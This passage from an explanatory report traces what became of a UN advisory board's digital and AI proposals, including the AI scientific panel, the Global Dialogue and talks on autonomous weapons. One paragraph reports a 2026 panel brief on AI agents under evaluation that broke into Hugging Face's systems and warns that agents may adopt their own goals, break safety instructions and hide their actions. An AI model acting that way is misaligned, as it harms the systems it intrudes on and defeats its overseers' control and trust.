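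This is slightly at odds with her case for representation, because a coalition of four leaves out nearly everyone. She answered that coalitions can change the balance of power and so, over time, make multilateralism itself "more progressive and more effective". She has not drawn a lesson for AI from this, or from her arguments on the IMF, pandemics and tax.

### How her views compare with the Board's

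In the digital chapter of its 2023 report, the Board worried most about countries writing rules that do not fit together, while Ghosh worries about who wrote the rules and who profits from them. She regards TRIPS as harmful even though it applies nearly everywhere, so she would be unlikely to count a common standard as progress just because it is common. Her objection to the Indonesian trade deal also puts her closer to the Board's critics on data flows than to its hopes for openness, though she has not criticised the Board's data proposals by name.

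Patents, tax and market power, which are central to Ghosh's work, have only a marginal place in the digital chapter. The Board came much closer to her views in its environmental chapter, where it criticized private monopolies over clean technology. Ghosh and her co-authors had published their article on climate and patents in the summer of 2022, while the Board was at work. She may have pressed the point, but other members or the secretariat could easily have raised it too.

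Ghosh and the Board also differ over companies. The Board wanted to bring them formally into negotiations, while Ghosh writes mostly about companies that already have too much influence over governments, through lobbying and the threat of American retaliation on their behalf. She has not said that they should be kept out of talks on digital rules, and companies that take part openly may be easier to watch than those that lobby in private. But on her account, including them formally would do little good unless governments also reduced their power outside the talks, which she wants to do through tax, competition policy and wider access to knowledge.

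## What became of the proposals?

By December 2026, governments had adopted none of the Board's main proposals on digital technology and AI in the form it suggested. They had set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, which do some of what the Board wanted, and were still discussing data rules and autonomous weapons.

| The Board's proposal | Status | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
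| Global Commission on Just and Sustainable Digitalization | Dropped | Left it out of the Global Digital Compact in 2024 and the WSIS review in 2025 |
| International Decade for Data | Dropped | Left it out of both agreements |
| Global Data Compact by 2030 | Under discussion in another form | Asked a working group to recommend data principles |
| Data impact hub for emergencies | Adopted in another form | Promised better data systems for disasters, without the network of "first responders" |
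| Wider mandates for international courts | Dropped | Made no such change at the Summit of the Future |
| Timeline for common AI standards | Adopted in another form | Created the panel and the dialogue, but set no timeline for standards |
| Deadline for draft rules on autonomous weapons, then a move to the General Assembly | Under negotiation | Agreed in November 2026 to work on an "instrument" until 2028, in the same forum |
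| Global ban on nuclear launches outside human control | Not adopted | Several nuclear-armed states made political statements instead |

Some of these results resemble what the Board asked for, but the Board may not have caused them. Guterres had already proposed the Global Digital Compact in 2021, and the United Nations traces the AI panel to that Compact. The UN's separate Advisory Body on AI also recommended a scientific panel and a policy dialogue in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, published days before the summit.

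### The Global Digital Compact

Governments adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, the summit's main agreement. Russia and six other countries tried to add a clause against UN interference in countries' domestic affairs. The General Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider the amendment, and then adopted the whole package without a vote.

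The Compact is not legally binding. It covers internet access, human rights online, data and AI, and it led to three new bodies: a working group on data governance, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. On some other matters, governments only made promises. For example, the Board wanted international courts to be able to act on long internet shutdowns, but in the Compact governments just agreed to refrain from them.

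### The Commission and the data proposals

In the Compact, governments did not set up the Board's proposed task force to design the Commission. They passed over the Commission again in December 2025, at the 20-year review of the WSIS process, and made the Internet Governance Forum permanent instead. That leaves less room for a new institution, because the Board had suggested that the Commission might absorb the Forum's work. The next full review is not due until 2035. But the Forum still cannot make decisions, so the Board's complaint about powerless forums still applies.

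Data rules went to a working group under the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development. Half of its 54 members represent governments, and the rest come from companies, civil society, universities, technical bodies and international organisations. The Board had wanted a similarly mixed group to draft data principles. Governments asked the working group to report by the General Assembly's 81st session, which runs until September 2027, and to consider basic principles, interoperability, sharing the benefits of data, and moving data safely across borders.

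The list reflects both sides of the dispute between the Board and IT for Change, since it covers both who gains and how data should flow. The group can only make recommendations, but governments could still turn its principles into a Global Data Compact before the Board's 2030 deadline. They never launched the Decade for Data that was supposed to produce the compact.

The emergency data scheme fared slightly better. In the Compact, governments promised to develop open data systems for disaster warnings and crisis response by 2030. Unlike the Board's proposed hub, these systems would not get companies to commit their data in advance.

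### The scientific panel on AI

The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that they came from more than 2,600 candidates. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates. Guterres then recommended 40, with no more than two from any country, and the General Assembly voted on the list as a whole.

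The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert nominated by Russia, saying that this person had a role in managing a leading state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not reject just one.

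The panel's main job is to publish an annual report that brings together existing research on AI's capabilities, benefits and risks. According to the United Nations, it may also write shorter briefs on urgent matters and update the General Assembly up to twice a year, but its remit excludes military AI. The panel cannot make rules, and reviewing existing research will not fill every gap. If no one has tested whether chatbots refuse dangerous requests in Amharic, for example, the panel will have little to tell Ethiopia about that risk.

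The panel's first publication was a preliminary report, released on 1 July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven areas the report covers, including the science of AI, the economy, human rights and child safety. The panel's main warning was that governments need evidence to regulate AI well but may miss the chance to prevent harm if they wait for firm proof. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, said that science could not currently guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm.

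The second product of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published on 21 September, was a brief on a single incident. During the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel summarised the brief in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). It found that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, but it was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but said that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents.

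This was fast for a UN scientific body. The IPCC, one of the Board's models, takes several years over each main assessment, which would be of little use for AI. The panel also suggested in the brief that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. The Board had wanted governments to say something similar at the summit, but the panel speaks only for its experts, and no government has to accept its view.

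Whether governments listen to the panel will depend partly on whether they trust it. Governments want assessments that take account of politics, while scientists need freedom from political pressure. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that institutions lose their authority if they fail to balance the two. After the February vote, Britain urged the panel's members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

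### The Global Dialogue

The Dialogue is a meeting for governments and other interested groups. Its purpose is "to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned", according to the founding resolution quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* (2026). It cannot adopt a treaty, set a standard or tell a company what to do.

The first session of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The session produced a summary by its co-chairs, whom Brookings names as the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. They reported broad interest in closing the gaps between countries, building skills and infrastructure,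 and protecting human rights and children. Governments do not negotiate or sign this kind of summary, so it does not commit them to anything.

Observers disagreed more about what should follow the meeting than about its value. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, saw it as a rare opportunity at a time when countries and outside groups had fewer and fewer other ways to cooperate. The South Centre, a Geneva-based organisation of developing countries, wanted more than discussion. In its statement to the meeting, *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), it asked governments to fund and carry out their existing commitments, with measurable progress, and to help the Global South build its own AI skills.

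### How well is the Global South represented?

In 2024 the Advisory Body on AI examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the declaration from Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It found that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, were party to none of the seven. Seven countries were party to all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The remaining 68 of the UN's 193 members had joined some.

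The 118 countries that had no part in any of these initiatives make up 61% of UN members. The figure of seven is less informative, because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement, so only the G7's seven member countries could have taken part in all of them. The count also covers only the initiatives the Advisory Body chose, and it predates the UN panel and Dialogue.

Both new bodies are far more open. The 163 delegations in Geneva are equivalent to about 84% of the UN's membership. The panel includes experts from Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa, Uganda, Mexico and Pakistan, and two each from Germany and the United States, according to IISD. Mexico's representative praised the "solid balance" of regions and levels of technological development.

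These figures are not comparable with the 118, because a country can send a delegation to a two-day meeting without having any say over a rule, and panel members do not represent their governments. Attending also costs money. In November 2026 Zambia abstained on a UN draft resolution on AI because no one had secured funds for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue, planned for 2027. The Board's AI recommendation had not provided for such funding either.

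### Governments that object to a UN role

The United States is the main opponent of the panel and the Dialogue. Before the February vote on the panel, the US representative called them a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition in this century.

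Neither body can regulate anything, so the second complaint does not fit what governments created. It makes more sense as a worry about later regulation. If the panel's findings become the accepted account of AI's risks, other governments may use them to argue for binding rules, and many of the companies affected would be American.

Most governments took the opposite view in February. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, wanted international frameworks that "guarantee the fair inclusion of developing countries". China asked the panel to treat capacity building in poorer countries as a core issue. The European Union welcomed the panel too, and stressed that it must be independent.

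A later vote was much closer. On 25 November 2026, a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on the UN's role in non-military AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, as reported in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). It would be easy to conclude that opposition to the UN had grown from two countries to 57, but many of the objections were to this particular text:

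- The United States said that the draft favoured certain technologies and approaches over others.
- The EU said that it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN digital process before the real discussions had begun.
- Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural.

Norway and Switzerland voted against the draft as well, although both had joined the EU's statement welcoming the panel in February. Even Mexico, which voted in favour, asked governments to respect the mandates that the panel and Dialogue already had. The vote shows that support for a UN role is conditional and can depend on who proposes it.

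### Autonomous weapons

The Summit of the Future did not set the deadline the Board wanted for draft rules on autonomous weapons. In the Pact for the Future, governments agreed only to pursue the talks "with urgency" and to aim for an instrument, without settling its legal nature.

They came closer to a deadline in November 2026, when the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held a review conference in Geneva. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiating a draft protocol, a binding addition to the convention, in 2027. Peru's ambassador, who was due to chair the relevant committee, suggested finishing it by 2028, with 15 days of negotiations each year, according to Løvold (2026), *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

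Most countries initially supported a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened over the final night. The "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, governments were considering a promise to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly rejected those words, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and clearly saw the result as a defeat.

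The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, was more positive and called it a "significant achievement", though she accepted that others might view it less favourably. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), governments are to work on a possible accord by 2028 but have not committed to binding rules. Any one government can still block the result.

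The Board had foreseen this problem when it suggested moving the talks to the General Assembly. Such a move may have enough votes, since 163 countries supported a UN resolution on autonomous weapons in October 2026. It would also have a precedent in the 1990s, when governments unhappy with the same convention's rules on landmines negotiated a full ban elsewhere. Most countries joined that ban, but the United States, Russia and China did not. A treaty on autonomous weapons without them would leave out some of the countries most able to build such weapons.

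### Human control of nuclear weapons

There is no global ban on nuclear launches outside human control, but some nuclear-armed states have made narrower commitments. In 2022, before the Board reported, the United States, Britain and France said they would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should make such decisions.

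These are political statements, and there are no inspections to check whether governments follow them. Checking would be difficult even under a treaty, since few governments would let outsiders examine the software in their nuclear command systems. A ban would also need to define what counts as human control, because a person could formally approve a launch while relying almost entirely on an AI system's warning of an attack.

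On 4 December 2026, the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep those weapons under human control, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). None of the 75 has nuclear weapons, so they cannot put such a rule into practice themselves.
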